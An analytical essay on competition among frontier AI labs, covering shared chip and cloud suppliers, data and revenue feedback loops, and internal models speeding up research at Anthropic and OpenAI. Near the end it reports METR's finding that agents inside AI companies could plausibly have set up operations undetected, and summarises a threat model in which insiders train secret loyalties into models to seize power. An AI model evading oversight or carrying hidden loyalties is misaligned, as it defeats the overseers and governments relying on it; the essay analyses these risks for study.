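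Some suppliers also own part of the labs they serve. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and may provide up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion in April and may add up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for compute capacity. The agreements limit Google to 14.99% of the company and Amazon to 12%, though each can waive its own limit. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

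These stakes don't give the cloud providers control of Anthropic, and the shares that Google and Amazon bought this year don't carry votes. But if a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, Google loses a sale while it may gain rent for its chips, and its stake in Anthropic may rise in value. Google therefore has somewhat less to lose from Anthropic's success than an unconnected competitor would.

The labs depend on even fewer companies to manufacture their chips than to design them. Anthropic runs Claude on chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and its software moves work among them to save money and avoid relying on one supplier. But Narayanan and Kapur describe the Taiwanese company TSMC as having a near-monopoly in making the most advanced chips. A long interruption at TSMC would delay new capacity for all the leading labs, so using a second assistant would give customers little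 protection.

Shared suppliers also make a second assistant less useful in an outage. Suppose each of two labs is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If half of each lab's downtime comes from a cloud they share, both are down together about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year.

The outages of 3 September could have had a shared cause, but nobody has shown that they did. The AI Downside notes that none of the companies gave a clear explanation, and that users leaving one failed service may have overloaded the next. The last row of the overflow table shows how such an overload could happen. A's outage sends B 70 units of work on top of its own 30, but B has chips for only 60.

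A customer can't easily check how far two labs' suppliers overlap. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 supply, investment and hosting relationships. Anthropic and the partner named each other in only four of them. Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, for example, without naming it in the prospectus.

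Anthropic is trying to depend less on cloud providers by leasing equipment and data centres more directly. That would reduce its exposure to companies that sell competing models, but it makes Anthropic dependent on other companies. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the chip company Broadcom will both lease equipment to Anthropic and lend it up to $42 billion to pay the rent.

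## Whether customers' spending turns a market lead into a capability lead

A lab that leads in sales has more money to spend on its next model and more records of customers' work to learn from. If the next model is better as a result, it brings in more customers, and the lead grows. The market could tip toward one lab this way, giving it a lead in capability as well as sales, even if programmers don't care how many other people use the same assistant.

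### Learning from customers' work

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two firms whose products improve, up to a limit, as they collect data from more customers. In each period, all customers buy from the firm that offers better value. If each firm learns from the combined data of all its customers, the firm that wins the customers in one period also wins them in every later period.

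A firm that starts with less data can sometimes win. Suppose an established assistant is worth $1,000 a year to each customer and can't improve any further. A newcomer's assistant costs the same to run and is worth $800 now, but it would be worth $1,100 after a year of learning from customers. To win them, the newcomer has to charge each customer $200 less than its costs in the first year. It can then earn $100 a year from each. If it values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, those later profits are worth $900 now, well above the $200 discount. But if new models made its advantage obsolete after one year of profit, that profit would be worth only $90 now, less than the discount, so the newcomer wouldn't try.

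A firm can also learn about each customer separately, as an assistant does when it stores notes on one company's code. Hagiu and Wright show that this creates a switching cost that grows over time, but no network effect. When products learn in both ways, customers have a reason to choose the one they expect others to choose, because the more popular product will improve faster and they will find it hard to switch later.

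*Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) reaches a gloomier conclusion. In its model, data about users makes it cheaper to improve a product, and there is no limit to how good the product can become. The firm with more users can therefore always improve at lower cost, and almost any initial difference in quality is enough to tip the market toward one firm. After that, both firms nearly stop innovating. The smaller firm gives up because it knows the leader could match any improvement more cheaply, which leaves the leader with little reason to invest.

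The leader can also use its data to enter related markets. For example, records of coding agents' work might help a lab build agents for other office jobs. Huxiu describes Anthropic's Cowork, which carries out tasks using a customer's files and browser, as an attempt to bring Claude Code's way of working to non-programmers. Prüfer and Schottmüller find that making firms share their user data would stop the market from tipping.

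Whether a data advantage lasts depends largely on how quickly extra data stops being useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of the number of recorded coding sessions cuts an assistant's failures by 10%. If the second lab's assistant fails on 20 of every 100 tasks, a leader with 55 sessions for every 31 of the second lab's would fail on about 18. Even if every customer used both labs, a leader that received 90% of the work would have nine times as many sessions and would fail on about 14.

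### What coding sessions are worth to a lab

There is some evidence that labs can learn from coding sessions. In September 2025, Cursor reported that it had used data on whether users accepted earlier suggestions to train a new version of the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. However, it may take weeks to find out whether an agent redesigned a program well, whereas users accept or reject a suggested edit in a second.

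Labs may not be allowed to train on the most valuable coding sessions. In March 2023, OpenAI stopped training on API customers' data unless they opted in. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on the chats and Claude Code sessions of individual subscribers who allowed it, but the change didn't cover business accounts or API customers. Under terms like these, labs may get the least training data from the companies that spend the most.

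A lab with few customers can also make its own training data by having agents practise on public software projects and running the tests to see which attempts worked. If each attempt cost $3, a million attempts would cost $3 million, which is very little for a leading lab. The lab wouldn't learn from this practice which jobs customers find hard or whether they were happy with the result, so data from real customer sessions would still have some extra value.

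Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, accept that labs can learn from user data but say it is not the main source of improvement in models. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, published by the Mercatus Center, which generally favours light regulation, argues that new labs can buy enough training data or get it from open collections.

The history of coding assistants also suggests that the data advantage is weak. GitHub Copilot was the early leader and so had data from many coding sessions, but Claude Code overtook it. This is limited evidence, because Microsoft may have made little use of that data, and the early sessions recorded code suggestions rather than long tasks done by agents.

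### A training bill that doesn't depend on sales

The cost of training gives large labs a clearer advantage. Korinek and Vipra explain that a lab pays a large fixed cost to train a general model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each kind of work, and a relatively low cost each time someone uses it. The training cost is the same however many people use the model, so it takes a smaller share of a larger lab's revenue. A $10 billion training cost would be 18% of revenue for a lab with $55 billion in sales, 32% for one with $31 billion, and more than the entire revenue of one with $9 billion.

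Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading models has roughly tripled each year. They warn that as this cost rises, a market of a given size can support fewer labs, which pushes it toward a natural monopoly (a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several). But the market is growing too. For example, a market in which customers spend $100 billion a year can support four equal labs if labs can use 40% of their revenue for training and a leading model costs $10 billion. If the cost of a model then triples while the market doubles, the market can support only two, but if it grows fivefold, it can support six.

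Menlo Ventures estimates that companies' spending on AI grew more than fivefold in the year to September 2026. If training costs only tripled, the market could support more labs at the end of that year than at the start. But labs can respond to a larger market by training more expensive models. In 1991, the economist John Sutton argued that when firms compete by spending on quality, a growing market can lead existing firms to spend more without making room for new ones.

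Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the early web, when many companies lost money for years before a few survivors began to earn large profits. They suggest that the rising cost of training contributed to the takeovers of the start-ups Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai. But high costs didn't protect OpenAI's early lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4.

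### Who pays for research

In 2025, Anthropic depended on investors to cover its costs. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion that year, though $34 billion of this was an accounting charge. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts its operating loss at more than $8 billion.

By 2026, customers were covering those costs. Sacra, a company that researches private businesses, reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, not all of it to serve customers. Its revenue that quarter was about $17 billion, or 1.72 times as much.

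Anthropic still reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the loss came from a rise in the company's value. Investors held notes that they could exchange for shares, and accounting rules treat an increase in the value of such notes as a loss. Anthropic didn't have to pay that money out, so the loss didn't reduce its research budget. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

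OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with Anthropic's $11.6 billion, according to financial data obtained by *The Wall Street Journal* and cited by Huxiu. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that Anthropic counts the full price of Claude sales made through cloud companies, including the part those companies keep. This exaggerates Anthropic's lead, but the cloud companies would have to keep 42% of all its revenue to erase that lead.

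Selling models hasn't always covered the cost of replacing them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that in 2025, neither lab earned enough from its models, after the cost of running them, to offset the value its existing models and know-how lost as rivals improved. OpenAI's result depends on counting the cost of serving free ChatGPT users.

Google can pay for its models with profits from its other businesses. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) cites a forecast that the five largest American technology companies will spend $660 billion on capital investment in 2026, an average of $132 billion each. Much of that pays for data centres that also serve other products and cloud customers, so the total doesn't measure spending on AI research. But spending on this scale suggests that Google could choose to keep competing for years even with a small share of AI sales.

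### From a revenue gap to a research gap

In Menlo's latest survey, Anthropic received 55% of companies' spending on API access, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. To see what this split could mean for research, suppose the total is $100 billion a year. Suppose also that each lab spends 60% of its revenue on answering customers' requests, $5 billion on other costs such as sales and administration, and the rest on research, including training.

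| Billions of dollars a year | Largest lab | Second lab | Third lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 55.0 | 31.0 | 9.0 |
| Cost of answering requests | 33.0 | 18.6 | 5.4 |
| Other costs | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Left for research | 17.0 | 7.4 | −1.4 |
| Outside money needed to match the largest lab | 0 | 9.6 | 18.4 |

*An illustration. Only the revenue split comes from Menlo's survey, and it leaves out subscriptions such as ChatGPT's.*

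The largest lab has 1.8 times the second lab's revenue but 2.3 times as much money for research, because each has $5 billion in other costs. The third lab can't fund any research from its sales.

Investors could easily cover the second lab's gap for a while. Your AI Reference (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, enough to cover a gap of $9.6 billion a year for more than twelve years. But if the market tripled every year and the labs kept the same shares, the gap would grow from $9.6 billion in the first year to $28.8 billion in the second and $86.4 billion in the third. The $122 billion would run out just before the end of the third year.

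The market leader can also raise money from investors. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time. Anthropic sold about 6.7% of itself to raise that money, and OpenAI would have had to sell 7.6% at its March valuation of $852 billion. Being second in sales had therefore made raising money only slightly more expensive for OpenAI.

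Investors have also backed labs with hardly any customers. Asoni and colleagues cite reports from spring 2025 that start-ups founded by two former OpenAI executives, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, were raising money at valuations in the tens of billions of dollars. Korinek and Vipra note that xAI had one of the three highest-rated models within 17 months of its founding. But investors can lose confidence and withdraw funding, and a lab with less revenue would be affected sooner.

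### How strong the loop could be

A rough calculation shows how a gap in research budgets could feed back into sales. If spending on leading models triples each year, a lab with 2.3 times its rival's research budget is about nine months ahead in spending. Suppose it is also nine months ahead in capability and both labs charge the same prices. At the pace of progress that Zhang and colleagues measured, their model of demand implies that the leader would sell eight times as much as its rival, raising its share of the two labs' combined sales from 64% to 89%.

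A lead in spending probably produces a much smaller lead in capability, because ideas spread between labs, some research fails, and rivals can use outside money. In this calculation, the leader's share grows only if its nine-month lead in spending puts it more than about two and a half months ahead in capability, and shrinks if the capability lead is smaller.

The result also depends on how readily customers switch to a better model. The calculation uses data from OpenRouter, where switching is unusually easy. If customers responded half as strongly to differences in capability, the leader would need to be about five months ahead to keep its share from shrinking, so easy switching can strengthen this loop.

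Multi-homing weakens the loop if customers give a second lab steady work as insurance, whichever model is better. Suppose half of all spending stays evenly divided between the two labs and the other half follows the better model. A lab with a nine-month lead in capability would then get 69% of sales, instead of the 89% it would get if all spending followed the better model. Multi-homing may strengthen the loop if customers keep two accounts so that they can always move to the best model.

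### Multi-homing and the race to release

Customers who follow the best model also give labs more reason to spend on the next one. Suppose two equal labs share a $100 billion market and keep 40% of any extra revenue after the cost of serving customers. A lab that gets a quarter of a standard deviation ahead in capability wins about two-thirds of the spending that customers can move between labs. Holding that lead for a year is worth about $6.6 billion to the lab if customers can move all their spending, but only about $2 billion if they can move 30% of it.

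If both labs spend the $6.6 billion and their new models are equally good, neither gains any customers. Narayanan and Kapur call this an "upgrade treadmill", in which labs spend more than their entire revenue on training. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least three-quarters of spending on new model versions goes toward replacing what competitors have made obsolete.

This race can help rivals keep up, because a challenger with a better model can win revenue quickly, especially from customers who already have an account with it. On OpenRouter, about a third of the shift in use after a new release happens within three weeks and two-thirds within about two months. Since a model version loses half its revenue share in about twelve weeks, a challenger whose customers needed two months to approve it would miss much of the period when its model earns the most.

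Unlike the dominant firm in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, the leader can't safely stop improving either. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even if every lab with closed models stopped improving them, each would still lose about 41% of its share in a year to open-weight alternatives. Their model also suggests that competing labs release new versions more often than a cartel would. But Korinek and Vipra warn that competition can lead labs to cut corners on safety, a risk that Zhang and colleagues' calculation leaves out.

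The OECD's data fit the view that competition keeps several labs close together. Over three years, the number of labs with the best-performing model at some price rose from two to eight, and a model usually held that position for only a few months. But a lab can be counted for a cheap model of modest ability, so the rise doesn't show that eight labs could match the most capable model.

The same race can also push out labs that can't afford it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with a 60% profit margin, a new version must reach annualized sales of about three times its development cost within a month of launch to pay for itself. A small lab may not survive a single release that customers ignore, while a large lab can spread the risk over several versions and use what it learns from one to build the next.

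So far, competition seems to have left fewer labs able to fund themselves from sales, but more than one still at the front. Customers' use of several assistants helps the second lab keep earning revenue, but a third lab with 9% of sales depends much more on whether its owner or investors are willing to keep funding it.

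## Advantage gained inside a lab, outside the market

Even if customers stop buying a lab's products, the lab can still use a model that it never sold them. If that model helps the lab's researchers build the next one faster, the lab can pull ahead of its rivals in capability while its market share stays flat or falls.

### How a lab puts an unreleased model to work

A lab's researchers can use a new model as soon as training ends, while safety tests or a shortage of chips may delay its release for weeks or months. Much of their work is writing code, running experiments on small models and studying the results, and coding agents can do a growing part of it. The lab uses the better training methods found in these experiments to train a stronger model, which then takes over more of the work.

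A method that gets the same result from half the computing power is worth as much to a lab as twice the chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that Anthropic has sometimes called such improvements "compute multipliers". Rivals can buy more chips, but they can't use the method until they discover it or hear about it.

More than one lab has strong internal models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the most capable ones at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Progress Report*, 2026). It concluded that agents working inside AI companies could plausibly have set up a small operation of their own without anyone knowing, so a lab may not fully control its own internal advantage. Labs can also get more out of a given model than their customers can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards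 Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), observes that labs run their models with vastly more compute.

Customers who objected could leave, but a rich lab could carry on without them for a long time. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, about 13 times what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Each departing customer would also free chips that Anthropic could use for research.

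Customers have more influence over how long a lab delays releasing a good model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if two labs sold equally good models at the same price on OpenRouter, but one released each model six months later, that lab would get about a quarter of the other's sales. Customers who switch quickly therefore push labs to release their best models early. A lab that cared more about its lead than its sales could still accept the lost sales, or sell a weaker model and keep the stronger one for itself.

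Anthropic has already kept one model, Mythos Preview (April 2026), from most customers, giving it only to selected organizations through a programme called Glasswing. According to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic said in June that many other AI companies might have models of that class within 6 to 12 months. That would put them 8 to 14 months behind Mythos Preview, though the closest rival could be less far behind.

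### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose a lab's capability doubles every d months and a rival follows the same path three months later. The leader is then 2^(3/d) times as capable as the rival. If capability doubles once a year, the ratio is 2^(3/12), or 1.19. If it doubles every month, the ratio is 2³, or 8. The same three-month lag therefore leaves a larger gap in capability when progress is faster.

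| Capability doubles every | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 6 months | 1.12 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.26 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |

*The leader's capability divided by the follower's, if both follow the same path.*

The lead stays at three months only if each lab's speed depends solely on the quality of its own models. The rival then speeds up at the same stage of progress as the leader did. If the leader also has more chips for experiments, the rival will take longer to make the same progress, and the lead will grow in months too. If the rival can learn from the leader's work, the lead will shrink.

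A ratio of 8 also requires the leader to have doubled monthly for the whole three months. If the leader switched from yearly to monthly doubling only one month ago, the ratio is about 2.2, and the rival has two more months before it reaches 8.

The meaning of "eight times as capable" also depends on what we measure. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla found for closed models, a rival three months behind can handle tasks of about 8 hours when the leader can handle 12. If progress were four times as fast, the same three-month lag would limit the rival to about 2.6 hours. The larger gap would matter a great deal to a programmer, but neither gap would by itself let a lab defeat its rivals.

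Estimating a real lead in months is harder. *Over eight months of progress in two* compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on an index that combines many benchmarks, a gain that would have taken about six months at the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year. But the article also estimates that growth had become 4.28 times as fast, which makes those two months equal to 8.6 months of progress at the earlier rate.

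### Anthropic's research speed

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

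The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other labs' models gave a ratio of 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other labs do.

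Customers choosing between assistants see only the released models, so they could have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz says the public scores fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, but that the scores of internal models rule this out.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. If half of past progress came from better methods and half from more training compute, and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Improving methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace of improvement with the same experimental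 compute takes nine times as much work (3²).

Cotra allows for a range of 4 to 9, then raises the figure to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about 12. These numbers are very uncertain, but they show why merely doubling progress could involve a large change in how research gets done.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, ten times as much labour speeds up progress about 3.5 times. If compute grows in step with labour, 3.5 times as much of each produces the same speedup.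 On this account, a rival with money could reproduce much of the acceleration by buying chips, without an equally good internal model.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore come from the same technique, large-scale reinforcement learning, producing results a year later. In that case, Anthropic overtook OpenAI even though OpenAI had about a year's head start with one of the most important methods of the period.

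Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, Anthropic knows useful things that its rivals don't, and is preserving part of its lead by keeping them secret. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR itself had only restricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

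Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its main safety policy, has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version stated this with less certainty. One of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

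In early November, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. This is a forecast, so it doesn't confirm METR's estimate. Anthropic also had an interest in telling investors that its research was speeding up. Mowshowitz reads the original filing as a plan built around "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

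### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published different evidence: its record of pretraining loss for models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, while acknowledging that it would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

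Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 of these models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. These rates come from a fit that leaves out an internal model OpenAI also plotted.

This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming useful seven times as fast. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that GPT-4o and the later o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss doesn't measure. The capability indices also show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)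 reports METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

The faster fall could also be a one-off. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the delayed research and spare compute all at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up in 2026, and the pace should slow once it has used the backlog.

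Anthropic responded with its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that labs rarely share such data. The two curves don't show which lab is ahead, because labs test on different text and split it into tokens differently. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers loss more useful for tracking one lab's models over time than for comparing labs.

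### Two labs, the same discoveries

Recent work in mathematics and computer science allows a more direct comparison of what the two labs' internal models can do. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October.

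On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. On 5 December, the labs announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

If the true gap between the labs were ten days, it would give the leader little advantage even during very fast progress. If capability doubled every month, a lab ten days ahead would be only 1.26 times as capable as its rival.

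Release dates don't measure the gap very well, though. A lab that has been withholding a result may publish it on hearing that a rival is about to publish. If one lab had proved VP ≠ VNP in August and the other in November, both could have released their proofs on the same day. A rumour can also close a gap, because a lab that learns a hypothesis is false can stop trying to prove it and put all its compute into refuting it.

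Even independent discoveries would leave some doubt, because luck affects when a model solves any particular problem. Suppose two labs solved the same three problems, each within two weeks of the other, and luck typically shifts each lab's date by two months (one standard deviation, in a normal distribution). Those ties would be about five times as likely if the labs were level as if one were three months ahead. If luck typically shifted the dates by only one month, the ties would be more than 600 times as likely. We don't know which shift is closer to the truth, and people remember ties better than problems that only one lab solved.

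I think the three results are good evidence that neither lab was a year ahead of the other in this kind of work, but much weaker evidence against a lead of two or three months.

The cryptographic findings matter most for a decisive advantage, because a private company that could secretly break other people's encryption could use that ability without a state's backing. Two labs had such findings, so neither could count on being the only one, and both told the US government before the public.

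### Whether a lead of months could be decisive

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether one project gets far ahead of the others depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the change takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before another begins. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together. Bostrom thought a change lasting months or years could go either way, because leaders in past technology races were often ahead by a few months to a few years.

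Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) challenged the reassuring half of that argument. It argues that gradual change can still be fast by historical standards, so a lead of ordinary length contains an extraordinary amount of progress. Ideas spread through hiring, spying and copying, which needn't speed up just because research does. A leader can also stop sharing what it used to publish or sell. As the table above shows, a six-month lead amounts to a factor of 1.41 with yearly doubling and 64 with monthly doubling, even if there is no sudden jump.

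Kokotajlo's argument needs progress to keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better models. The question is whether each cycle takes less time than the last, even with a fixed amount of compute.

METR's findings made Davidson much more confident about the first step, but only slightly more confident about the second. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. But progress could still hit a limit at several times today's pace. Davidson calls an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability, "far from inevitable".

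A limit of that kind would also limit the advantage a lead provides. With task length doubling every 5.5 months and progress capped at four times that pace, a three-month lead would never provide more than about a 4.5-fold advantage in task length.

Narayanan and Kapur doubt a runaway lead for a different reason. They say the main methods of building models have spread so quickly that the leading labs adopted them at almost the same time, and that a break large enough to remake the competition would be unprecedented. METR's estimate is compatible with this, since a doubling over a year is not a sudden break. But Narayanan and Kapur's evidence comes from methods that labs had already put into products or papers, so it would not include a lab that kept its best method secret.

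Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects the whole process to take longer. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20% and gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Erdil argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that AI research depends on large experiments as well as clever ideas, and that models still lacked abilities that many jobs require. If Erdil is right, a lead of a few months will stay modest for years. But a 20% chance within about two years is still high for an event that could leave one company ahead of everyone else.

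Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) suggests one way a lab could turn better models into power over its rivals. People who seize power have usually needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work instead. A few people with sole access to the strongest models could use them to plan, attack computer systems or design weapons. They could also train secret loyalties into models that the government and army later adopt.

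Taking control this way would require much less than a lead over every rival in every field. If a lab's executives could secretly influence the models that run a country's defences, a competitor with equally good models might not notice in time. Market share could help the executives, because the institutions they would want to influence may already use a popular model. But the plot would succeed only if the models obeyed, the lab's other staff did not notice, and the government's checks failed.

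### How rivals could catch up

A researcher who moves to a rival lab can reveal which approaches worked and which ones wasted a year, even without taking any files. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and other researchers have moved between the leading labs since. What they know becomes less useful if research speeds up. If capability doubles every month instead of every year, three-month-old knowledge is three doublings out of date instead of a quarter of one. If agents do most of the experiments, fewer employees will know the details.

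Someone who stole the weights of the leading lab's current model could close the gap at once, as long as they had the chips to run it. But they would not get the lab's research records or its next model, so the gap would open again unless the stolen model helped them do research as quickly as the lab does.

Distillation is the catch-up method that secrecy blocks best. A rival sends a model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. It can do this with any model it can buy access to, but not with one that never leaves the lab. A lab can therefore protect its lead by keeping its best model private, but it gives up the money it would earn from selling access. Open-weight labs that depend on distillation would fall further behind if the leading labs did this.

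Governments could act more forcefully than competitors. They could require labs to share safety information, give several institutions access to the strongest models, or order the leading lab to stop. Pachocki has proposed that labs adopt common limits on loss and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit like this could shrink a lead. If the leading lab reached it three months before its rival and had to wait five months, the rival would catch up before the leader could move on.

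The leader could keep making progress while it waited. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the time to find better training methods. A lab with the best internal model would probably find more of these methods, and it could use them all once the limit rose. Kaplan agrees that labs must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, but considers loss alone an incomplete basis for a limit.

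Government help could also make one lab stronger. A state that relied on a single lab for cyber defence might give it chips, money and protection from spies, which would remove several ways for rivals to catch up. The lab would also have state backing, which a private company lacks, if it wanted to use its capabilities as an open threat.

To prevent this, a government would first have to find out how far ahead a lab was. METR saw Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic invited it in, and Anthropic decided what the public could read. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would let legislators see the redacted evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.
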